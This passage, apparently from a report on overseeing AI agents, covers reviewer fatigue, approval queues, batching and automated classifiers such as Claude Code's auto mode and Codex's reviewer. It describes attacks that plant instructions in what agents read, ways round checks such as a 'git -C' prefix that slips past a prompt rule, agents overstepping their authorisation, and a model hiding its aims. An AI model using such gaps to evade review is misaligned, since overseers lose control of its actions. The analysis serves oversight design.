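The reviewer catches everything up to request C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then tried different thresholds and recorded the share of dangerous actions that went ahead:

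| Requests before reliability falls (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that went ahead at the best share | Dangerous actions that went ahead when all were escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even at the best share, the guard sent the reviewer 80 to 90 of the 125 actions, so the table doesn't support asking rarely. Increasing C from 10 to 50 also helped much more than choosing the best threshold. It cut the share of dangerous actions that went ahead from 56% to 22%, while the choice of threshold changed that share by 13 to 17 percentage points.

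The formula lowers reliability only for later requests, so the order of requests matters. Suppose C is 25 and the reviewer sees all 83 dangerous actions before any safe ones. Under the formula, about 37% of the dangerous actions would go ahead even if the guard escalated everything, compared with 42% at the best threshold in the table. No guard could order the actions perfectly without already knowing which were dangerous, but the calculation shows that the damage comes from safe requests that arrive before dangerous ones.

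Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming fatigue. Nobody fitted the two-point drop per request to real reviewers, and the labels are one person's judgements. A reviewer who starts at 100% is also far better than Anthropic's testers, who approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The result would also change if the guard held the other actions instead of releasing them. In the company's example, with 20 requests sent, expected harm is 92 if the company releases the other 180 actions and 20 if it holds them.

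### What people do when they review agents

The studies by Turan, Zhang, Alves and their colleagues all used simulated reviewers. More recent experiments with people support parts of the decision rule but don't provide the curve it needs.

The most direct test of sending fewer requests is in Yan's experiment, which compared two randomly assigned groups. One group answered all 18 prompts. The other, of 44 people, saw only ten because a model had first let eight harmless actions through. Both groups saw the same seven overreaching actions.

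The second group, which saw fewer prompts, blocked 53.9% of the seven harmful ones, compared with 59.6% in the first group. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that fewer prompts made people more careful. Harmful prompts weren't rare for the second group, since they made up seven of its ten. People may have relaxed because they knew that a model was checking too. A session of 18 prompts is also too short to tire anyone much, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with 80 or 200.

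The content of the prompt made a larger difference in an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They studied actions that look harmless out of context. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later fills a file called report.csv with the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem.

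Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
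| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The summary's advantage over the log may be due to chance. The estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The gap between the first and last prompts is much larger, and the last also took twice as long.

At these speeds, a reviewer could answer 73 short prompts in 20 minutes, or 36 prompts with a summary. If the catch rates stayed at 45% for short prompts and 76% for those with a summary, and the reviewer started with the most dangerous of the company's 200 actions, the short prompts would avert harm of 114 and the prompts with a summary 164. A company should therefore improve its prompts before it calculates how many to send, because better prompts will change the answer.

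But people rated the fuller prompts as more work than the short description (43 versus 27 on a 100-point scale). The fuller prompts might tire people sooner over a whole day, and 12 decisions are too few to tell. The volunteers also expected to judge approvals, and half the requests they saw were harmful, so they would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary work.

Having more time doesn't guarantee a better review either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose those defects. Halving such a reviewer's queue would give them more time for the same unhelpful checks.

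The effect of past requests may also last longer than a day. FALCON treats the person as fresh at the start of each session. But in Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers, the rise in approvals followed the number of reviews a person had done much more closely than the calendar date. If the cause is habituation, each harmless request sent today slightly lowers the catch rate next month, and a rule that resets every morning will send too many requests.

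### Disagreement about what is risky

The decision rule also needs a value of v for each action, and people often disagree about which actions are risky. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, had three computer science students judge 156 situations in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three chose the same response in 79 situations, only two agreed in 70, and each chose a different response in seven. Their agreement on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

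Some of the disagreement was about what an instruction permits. When a user had asked for a calendar change, 80.6% of the students' votes were for letting the agent act. When the user had asked only for something narrower, such as a list of conflicts, 52.8% of the votes were still for letting it act, with students split over whether this was initiative or overreach.

People agree even less about the right moment to step in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three people the same instructions and the same record of 56 actions by a coding agent. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists, and their agreement score was 0.05, barely above chance. The study used only one record, and the agent eventually fixed the bug, so there may have been no obvious moment to interrupt it.

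Clear written criteria seem to help reviewers agree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts used a safety protocol to label the actions of phone-operating agents, and their agreement was about 0.75. However, they judged whether an action was safe, which is a narrower question than whether a person would want to be asked. Turan reports agreement of 0.52 on the 125 actions, but the three reviewers were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict roles. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, which shows how far attitude to risk can move a threshold but not how much real reviewers differ.

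A company could ask a model to estimate v instead, but models' decisions don't always depend on the stakes. Pochampally tested ten models on pairs of situations that were meant to differ in one respect, such as whether a file could be recovered. The model that agreed most often with the students never changed its decision in the 12 pairs where the cost of a mistake changed, so it would estimate v poorly, since v depends directly on that cost. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

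All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that lets the agent decide when to ask may therefore get far fewer requests than it expected from its tests, so the harness should apply the threshold instead.

A company that can't tell which actions are dangerous has to send more requests to find the harmful ones. In the worked example, the company ranked the actions correctly, so the 20 requests sent to the first reviewer contain 200 of the 272 units of expected harm. If the ranking were worthless, 20 requests would contain only about 27 units on average, and the reviewer would avert 24. The company would then do best to send 100 requests, because the reviewer would avert 68 units even though their catch rate would drop to 50%.

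An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviews it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 200 actions a day, that is a difference of about 19 reviews, almost as many as the first reviewer in the example should receive in a day.

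## When to ask now, ask in batches or hold the action

The rule for how many requests to send determines which actions a person reviews. A company still has to decide when the reviewer sees each request and what the agent does in the meantime.

### Two questions for each request

A harness can sort requests by two questions: can anyone undo the action, and what does it cost to wait for an answer?

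Agents should batch requests for reversible actions that can wait. Suppose an agent wants to merge duplicate entries in a company's address book, which keeps old versions for a year. Nobody needs the merge today, so the reviewer can review it in the afternoon with similar requests.

When an action is reversible but waiting could cause serious harm, the agent should act first and tell the reviewer straight away. For example, an agent sees someone log in to an employee's account from two continents within ten minutes. It suspends the account, because a thief could copy thousands of files while a request sat in the queue, and an administrator can restore the account in a minute. People should agree in advance which actions agents may take without approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid review by treating everything as urgent.

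The harness should hold an irreversible action when waiting does little harm. If an agent tries to delete old backups to save $3 a day in storage, a week's delay costs $21, while a wrong deletion might destroy the only copy of the company's accounts.

The hardest requests are for irreversible actions that can't wait, and they justify interrupting the reviewer. Suppose the company will lose a $1,000 discount unless it pays a $50,000 invoice by five o'clock, but the supplier's bank details changed last week. If a fraudster changed them, the company may never recover the money. The agent should ask at once and look for a way to give the reviewer more time, such as requesting another day to pay.

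A rough calculation can help in doubtful cases. As before, v is the action's expected harm. For a reversible action, the loss is only the cost of undoing it plus any damage that happens before then. If the reviewer catches a share c of harmful requests and waiting costs w an hour, holding the action for t hours is worthwhile if

c · v > w · t

If there is a 10% chance that the new bank details are fraudulent, v is $5,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of fraud would avert $3,000 on average, so holding the payment is worth the lost discount. If the details had not changed and the chance of fraud were 0.5%, review would avert only $150, and holding the payment would cost more than it saved. But the company should decide beforehand to let agents pay known suppliers at unchanged account numbers without review, rather than let a payment through merely because nobody answered in time.

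Whether anyone can undo an action often depends on how soon they try. A deleted file may stay in a recycling folder for 30 days, so someone has to review the deletion before then. An agent can reverse a wrong price on a website in seconds, but by then customers may have placed orders. Foster proposes that each tool's interface should label which actions are reversible, so that an unsure agent can prefer those and demand a stronger justification for the rest. The harness should apply these labels itself, since Pochampally found that models can ignore the stakes. It should treat any unlabeled action as irreversible.

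### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Waiting for a person during a long task can take a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to put a question to someone, or making its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

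The October version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), distinguishes between misunderstanding a task and carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask about them where appropriate. To limit the damage from mistakes in carrying out a task, it should control side effects and express uncertainty. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the real world. An agent preparing a mailing could therefore choose the file name without asking, but should check whether "all customers" includes people who have closed their accounts.

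OpenAI's advice on when to ask questions depends on how much the agent is guessing, and Anthropic's advice on when to pause depends on what the action might destroy. Both tests are useful because an agent can be sure what the user wants and still be wrong.

Neither document can guarantee what a model will do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. Foster argues for enforcing important limits outside the model, in a small mechanism that people can check, so that unsafe actions cannot run no matter what the model proposes. The harness should therefore hold an irreversible command even if the agent has decided not to ask.

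### How long requests wait

The company's reviewer takes three minutes per request, or 20 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random, the average time from request to answer, in hours, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
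|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 22 | All of it | No stable average; the backlog grows by two requests an hour |

These times include the three minutes of review. They rise steeply because the reviewer can't use idle minutes to review requests that haven't arrived yet. When five requests arrive together, a reviewer with room for only one extra request an hour takes a long time to clear the queue.

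The formula assumes that one reviewer answers requests in the order they arrive, that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average wait would be 9 minutes at 16 requests an hour and about 32 minutes at 19. If many agents started work at nine o'clock and sent their requests together, waits would be longer. The figures are long-run averages. At 19 requests an hour, a four-hour session that began with an empty queue would usually end before the average wait reached 60 minutes, although the leftover requests would lengthen the next day's queue.

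The reviewer can complete 80 requests in four hours, or 20 an hour, only if another request is always waiting, as it would be in a batch. If the company wants an answer within 15 minutes on average, it can send the reviewer about 64 requests a day.

When a reviewer is near capacity, a small cut in requests shortens the wait a lot. If the agents reduce their requests from 19 an hour to 16, a 16% drop, the average wait falls by three quarters. If they keep sending 19 but a second reviewer shares the queue, the average wait falls to about four minutes, and it would be just over four minutes even at 22 an hour. Putting urgent requests first shortens their wait, but it lengthens the wait for the others and adds no capacity.

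Following the advice to keep working while waiting can lengthen the queue, because each new task may add another request. The harness should therefore limit the number of pending requests, for example by starting no new tasks that are likely to need approval once eight requests are in the queue. Agents could still search for information or prepare drafts.

### What happens when nobody answers

A company could keep the queue from growing by having the harness approve and carry out any action that nobody has answered within 30 minutes. If the reviewer can answer at most 20 requests an hour and agents send 22, at least two actions an hour would go ahead unreviewed. At 40 requests an hour, at least half would. The company's record of waiting times would still look excellent, because no request would wait more than half an hour. The company would see the delay from slower agents or the expense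 of another reviewer, but it might not see the risk of automatic approval until a harmful action went through.

When a request reaches its time limit, the harness should show it to someone else or display it more prominently, but it should not approve the action. For the $50,000 payment, the harness might alert the reviewer immediately and a colleague ten minutes later. If neither has answered by five o'clock, it should keep holding the payment. The suspended account should stay suspended while the harness looks for another administrator. The request to delete backups can wait for weeks, with an occasional reminder, or expire and count as refused. If the agent no longer needs an action, it should withdraw the request so that nobody spends three minutes reviewing it.

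The harness should record expired requests separately from refusals. If it counted expired harmful requests as catches, a reviewer who never answered would appear to have a catch rate of 100%.

Approvals also need a time limit. Suppose that at ten o'clock a reviewer approves deleting a folder, but the agent doesn't start until four. In the meantime, a colleague saves a contract there. Before the agent deletes the folder, the harness should check that the contents still match what the reviewer saw, and ask again if they don't.

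### When to interrupt

Interruptions can cause mistakes, though the evidence from hospitals is mixed. Westbrook and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses in two Sydney hospitals giving patients 4,271 medications (*Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*). The nurses made at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in 25.3% of administrations without interruptions and 38.9% of those with three. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four.

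The observations don't establish that interruptions caused the errors, because a difficult patient might lead to both. They also include only about 175 administrations with exactly three interruptions. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021), a trial with 178 nurses in France, found no association between interruptions and errors. The researchers randomly assigned 14 hospital units to use vests that asked people not to interrupt and 15 to carry on as usual. Error rates were 7.1% with the vests and 6.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But the vests didn't clearly reduce interruptions, so the trial couldn't show whether fewer interruptions would have prevented errors.

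A simulation gives more direct evidence, because the researchers could control the interruptions. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted than when not. The researchers then designed safeguards, but 11 of 19 interrupted nurses still made an error when checking the volume of medicine in a syringe, down from 16 of 18 without the safeguards.

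A reviewer halfway through a long script is in a similar position to those nurses, so the harness shouldn't open a new approval prompt until the reviewer finishes the current one, unless the new request is urgent. When a programmer supervises an agent while writing code, each prompt also interrupts the programmer's own work. Research on computer notifications suggests that a short delay can help.

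Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied "bounded deferral". If a user is busy when an alert arrives, the computer holds the alert until the user is free or a set time limit passes. The researchers examined three days of computer activity from 113 Microsoft employees, who had set their own rules for what counted as busy, and found that the average busy spell lasted only 43 seconds.

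An alert that arrives at random is more likely to land in a long busy spell than a short one. With the variation that Horvitz and colleagues report, the average wait would be (43.12² + 51.79²) / (2 × 43.12), or about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell of about 43 seconds.

The researchers then compared two employees' activity with a week of their incoming email. With a four-minute limit, the number of alerts that arrived while they were busy would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. The researchers calculated these figures from logs, and neither employee worked with the delays.

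Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, tested software that detects natural breaks in a task, such as a switch from writing code to running it. Sixteen students spent about two hours on programming or diagram editing and received 16 notifications each, either immediately or at the next break the software detected. Waiting for a break reduced self-reported frustration by 20% and the time to acknowledge a notification by 25%. The average delay was about 90 seconds, even though the software detected only 59% of breaks in programming and 52% in diagram editing.

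The students preferred to see notifications about their current task while they were working on it, and more general ones after they had left it. An agent's question about a file the programmer is editing could therefore appear at the next short break, and a question about another project could wait longer. But Iqbal and Bailey measured reaction time and frustration, so their results don't show whether people make better decisions about approval prompts at a break.

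A 90-second delay matters little for most requests, because they can wait ten times as long in the reviewer's queue. For the payment or the stolen account, the harness should allow a shorter delay or none. Staff who review for the whole session need less help with timing, because they have a natural break after each request.

### Batches and well-being

Batching delays requests so that the reviewer can deal with several together. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested a similar arrangement in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*. They randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to receive notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all for two weeks. The table shows how each group differed, in standard deviations, from the group that received notifications as usual. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference.

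| What participants reported | Three times a day | Every hour | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.74 |
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Productivity | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Feeling that they were missing notifications | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Anxiety | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

Receiving phone notifications in three batches a day helped most, while hourly batches did little except make people feel less interrupted. Receiving no notifications made people more anxious. These findings are mostly self-reported and exclude another 108 people who completed too few of the surveys. Phone records showed that people with three batches a day unlocked their phones 37 times, compared with 57 for those who received notifications as usual.

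The trial didn't measure the quality of anyone's decisions, so it supports batching as a way to reduce distraction but isn't evidence that reviewers would catch more harmful requests. Participants could also open an app at any time to look for urgent messages, and reviewers need the same freedom to check the queue between batches. On the trial's schedule, a request that arrived at random between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. would wait three hours on average, so urgent requests shouldn't be batched.

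### Making a batch reviewable

A batch is easiest to review when it shows related actions as one change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present it as a "diff", which shows the old content and what would replace it. If an agent renames a product on 60 help pages, the reviewer could see the old and new names and a list of the pages, instead of 60 prompts. Showing actions together can also expose a problem that isn't visible in any one of them, such as the raw invoices in the auditor's file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

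The harness should also merge duplicates. If three agents ask to install the same version of the same software in the same place, the reviewer needs to answer only once. If one asks for a different version, the reviewer should see that request separately. Showing separate prompts together is a poor substitute for merging them, since Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them per visit. Similarly, one junior doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed wanted a single alert once all the blood tests a doctor had ordered were back.

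The riskiest request should come first and have its own decision. Suppose a batch contains the 60 page edits, 12 address-book changes and a request to delete a customer database. The reviewer should decide on the deletion while still fresh, before seeing the rest, and approving the edits should not also approve the deletion. The harness can rank the remaining requests from most to least expected harm, so that the least dangerous ones are left over if the reviewer runs out of time. It should hold those until the next batch.

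Reviewers also need to be able to approve part of a batch. If they can only accept or reject all 60 edits, one doubtful edit will hold up 59 harmless ones, which gives the reviewer a reason to overlook the problem. The harness should still keep together actions that depend on each other, such as creating a folder and moving files into it.

### How a batch can fail

Batch review fails most easily when one button approves everything. A reviewer who would have needed two hours to examine 40 requests can then clear them in a second. If the harness records this as one approval, the reviewer's load will appear to fall by 97.5%, although the agents are carrying out just as many actions. The company should count the actions in each batch as well as the decisions, and offer a single approval only for actions that amount to one change.

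A batch of harmless actions can also contain a harmful one. Suppose 59 of the agent's 60 page edits change the product's name, and the other changes the bank account on the payment page. A reviewer who checks five pages at random has only a one-in-twelve chance of seeing the account change. The harness can reduce this risk by comparing every edit with the agent's stated purpose and separately showing any that do something else. Ordinary software can do this reliably for a simple name change but not for a rewrite of 60 pages, so for a rewrite the reviewer would have to read more pages or the agent would have to submit smaller batches.

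The company can measure both problems with seeded tests, placing the same kind of harmful request sometimes on its own and sometimes in the middle of a batch, then comparing the catch rates. If reviewers catch 80% of these requests when they appear alone and 40% when they appear in batches, batching saves time but makes reviewers miss three times as many.

Batching can also mean that the reviewer sees an action only after it has taken effect. An agent that finishes a unit of work before showing it to anyone may already have sent the emails or deleted the files, and the reviewer can then only ask for repairs. The agent should therefore prepare the work without putting it into effect. It can edit a copy of the help pages, leave emails as drafts and set up payments that the bank won't release without approval. The reviewer then sees the finished work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and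 can still stop it from taking effect.

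## When an automated check can take part of the load

An automated check can handle some requests so that a reviewer doesn't have to read them, whereas batching and holding only change when the reviewer sees them. A second model evaluates a risky action before the harness carries it out. If the model blocks the action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

An automated check can greatly reduce the number of requests that reach a human reviewer. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach, and it needs approval to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted someone. The automatic reviewer allowed 713 of these and refused seven. The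 agent found a safer route after four of the refusals, so only three actions needed a person. The safety of this arrangement depends mostly on the 713 actions that were allowed without human review.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode puts each action through a series of steps, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation. With some exceptions, the first step that applies decides:

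1. Rules set by the user or company allow the action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python code.
2. The harness allows actions that only read, and edits to most files in the project folder.
3. A classifier, which is a second model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, judges nearly everything else.

In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of commands, because a file or web page might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked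 up that ID or invented it.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

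### What it blocks and what it never approves

By default, auto mode blocks an agent from changing live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage or running code it has just downloaded. It also blocks actions that would weaken oversight, such as disabling a security test or starting another agent without approval prompts. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to grant full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing.

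Users can lift most blocks by naming the exact action. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the history of shared code. The user has to ask for it specifically, as in "force-push this branch", because "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it. The classifier should never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own categories of actions that the classifier should never approve.

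A company can also require a prompt before particular commands, such as "git push", which uploads code to a shared project. But this rule matches the start of the command as written, so a push that begins with "git -C" and a folder name doesn't trigger the prompt and goes to the classifier instead. Instructions in conversation are even less reliable. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but it rereads the conversation each time to find that instruction, which may disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation.

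### The return to a person

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. The user has to take over when review is hardest, because the agent has just tried several actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous, and the user may have been busy with something else. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The user therefore has more to catch up on, yet can resume auto mode just by approving the prompted action.

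At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the probability of three in a row by chance is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million, so the three blocks probably have a common cause. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. But an agent that keeps attempting something harmful would produce the same pattern, and users who have learned that the prompts usually follow a classifier mistake may approve the harmful action too. The harness should show them all the recent blocks beside the original instruction, so they can see what the agent has been trying to do.

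When auto mode launched, Anthropic's harness ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the harness now blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. The agent's repeated attempts may go unnoticed unless someone checks the record or the company has set up an alert.

Codex's harness interrupts the agent sooner, after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. A user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, but the automatic reviewer examines it again and can still refuse. This protects against a hurried approval better than letting one click restart everything.

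### How often the check is wrong

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. The formula used for seeded tests gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent took this as permission to force-push. Someone who gave that instruction would know what it meant and could catch the mistake, but a staff member reviewing other people's requests might misread it as the classifier did.

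An independent test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the launch version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instruction left the permitted scope or risk uncertain. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. More than a third of the agents' changes never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the underlying files.

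The exemption for project files explains only part of the result. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be ambiguous, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But a reviewer's help is most valuable in ambiguous cases, so a company shouldn't assume that the check will handle them. Anthropic had warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when it had too little information about the user's systems.

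Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it with artificial attacks and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The best evidence of improvement comes from attacks that Apollo kept secret, since Anthropic could not have tailored the classifier to them. The updated classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

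### The comparison of real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real work, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

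Users chose the mode themselves, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but manually checks every action on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the risky work, and their higher rate of harm won't prove that manual review is worse.

The flags could also distort the comparison. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 sessions in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because they run longer. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, so auto mode's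 true advantage could be larger than it looks. Anthropic could measure the difference by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and counting harm in all their sessions.

### Codex's automatic reviewer

The reviewer in Codex receives more evidence than Anthropic's classifier does, because it gets the results of commands as well as the commands and can look up missing facts. It might therefore detect that a file contains raw invoices when the user had agreed to send only totals. But those results can also include text that an attacker wrote to mislead the reviewer.

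In April 2026 Trębacz and colleagues reported that the automated reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It refused 99.3% of artificial attacks that planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate was 90.2% when other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions, were included, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI, so it seldom gets in the way. Like a user's 97% approval rate, that figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests went through.

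Trajectory Labs tested Codex and Claude Code in July with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. Planted instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against Codex with full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer, so the reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Against Claude Code, 0.09% succeeded without auto mode's check and none succeeded with it, so nearly all of its resistance came from the agent's own model. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards. The software developer Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

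Codex's reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, which leaves a gap like the one Ji and colleagues found in auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request look innocent.

### Assistants that learn from past approvals

An automated check could instead learn what a particular user tends to allow. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which of their data it could share in various situations. They then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from the choices of similar people. Its predictions were 85.1% accurate overall and 94.4% accurate when limited to those made with high confidence. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history from the person, and improved noticeably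 with decisions from just one to four earlier tasks.

Predicting people's decisions suits questions of taste. One person may let an agent give an airline their phone number while another would refuse, and neither is wrong. But participants also often allowed more or less than they should have, and a model that predicts people's decisions accurately will reproduce those errors.

Tired approvals make the problem worse, although the study didn't test them. If a user carelessly approves three uploads to a public website late one evening, an assistant that learned from those answers might approve a fourth the next morning without asking, when the rested user would have refused. The assistant would also look accurate. If a user approves 97% of requests, an assistant that approves everything matches 97% of the user's decisions but catches none of the requests the user would refuse.

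A company could reduce this risk by training the assistant only on decisions from periods when seeded tests showed a high catch rate. The assistant could also learn refusals automatically but ask the user to confirm any new permission. Even a check that doesn't learn can have this problem, since some of auto mode's misses happened because the user had approved something similar earlier in the session.

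### When both checks miss the same action

A company might have a person review actions that an automated check has already allowed. The share of harmful actions that gets past both is

joint miss rate = m · q

where m is the share that the automated check misses and q is the share of those that the person also misses. The person's overall miss rate can be a poor estimate of q. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful actions, of which the check misses 100 and the person, working alone, would miss 200:

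| How the failures overlap | Missed by the check, then by the person | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are unrelated | 20 of 100 | 2% |
| Some failures have the same cause | 60 of 100 | 6% |
| The person misses everything the check misses | 100 of 100 | 10% |

In the last row, the person catches 80% of harmful actions overall but none of those that get past the check, so the second review adds nothing. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, 110 commands got past both the testers and auto mode. If their failures had been unrelated, about 100 would have. The two numbers are close partly because the testers missed most commands.

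Two checks can make the same error because both lack a fact, such as the contents of a file. Two models may also have learned the same mistakes in training. Claude Code's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, from the same family as the agents it checks, so both might make the same error about what a command does. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier wouldn't help if the classifier made that error on its own.

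The automated check can also make harmful requests harder for the person to catch. Of the company's 200 daily candidates, ten are harmful. If the check blocks nine of them, a person who reviews the rest will see about one harmful request in 190 instead of one in 20, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The company should therefore measure q with seeded tests made from harmful actions that got past the check, not use a catch rate from before it added the check.

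Alternatively, the check can filter what the person sees. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. At the hypothetical company, that would leave 20 requests a day for a person to review. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes similar software that approves low-risk code changes and leaves risky ones to people. However, nobody sees a dangerous action that the check mistakes for a routine one.

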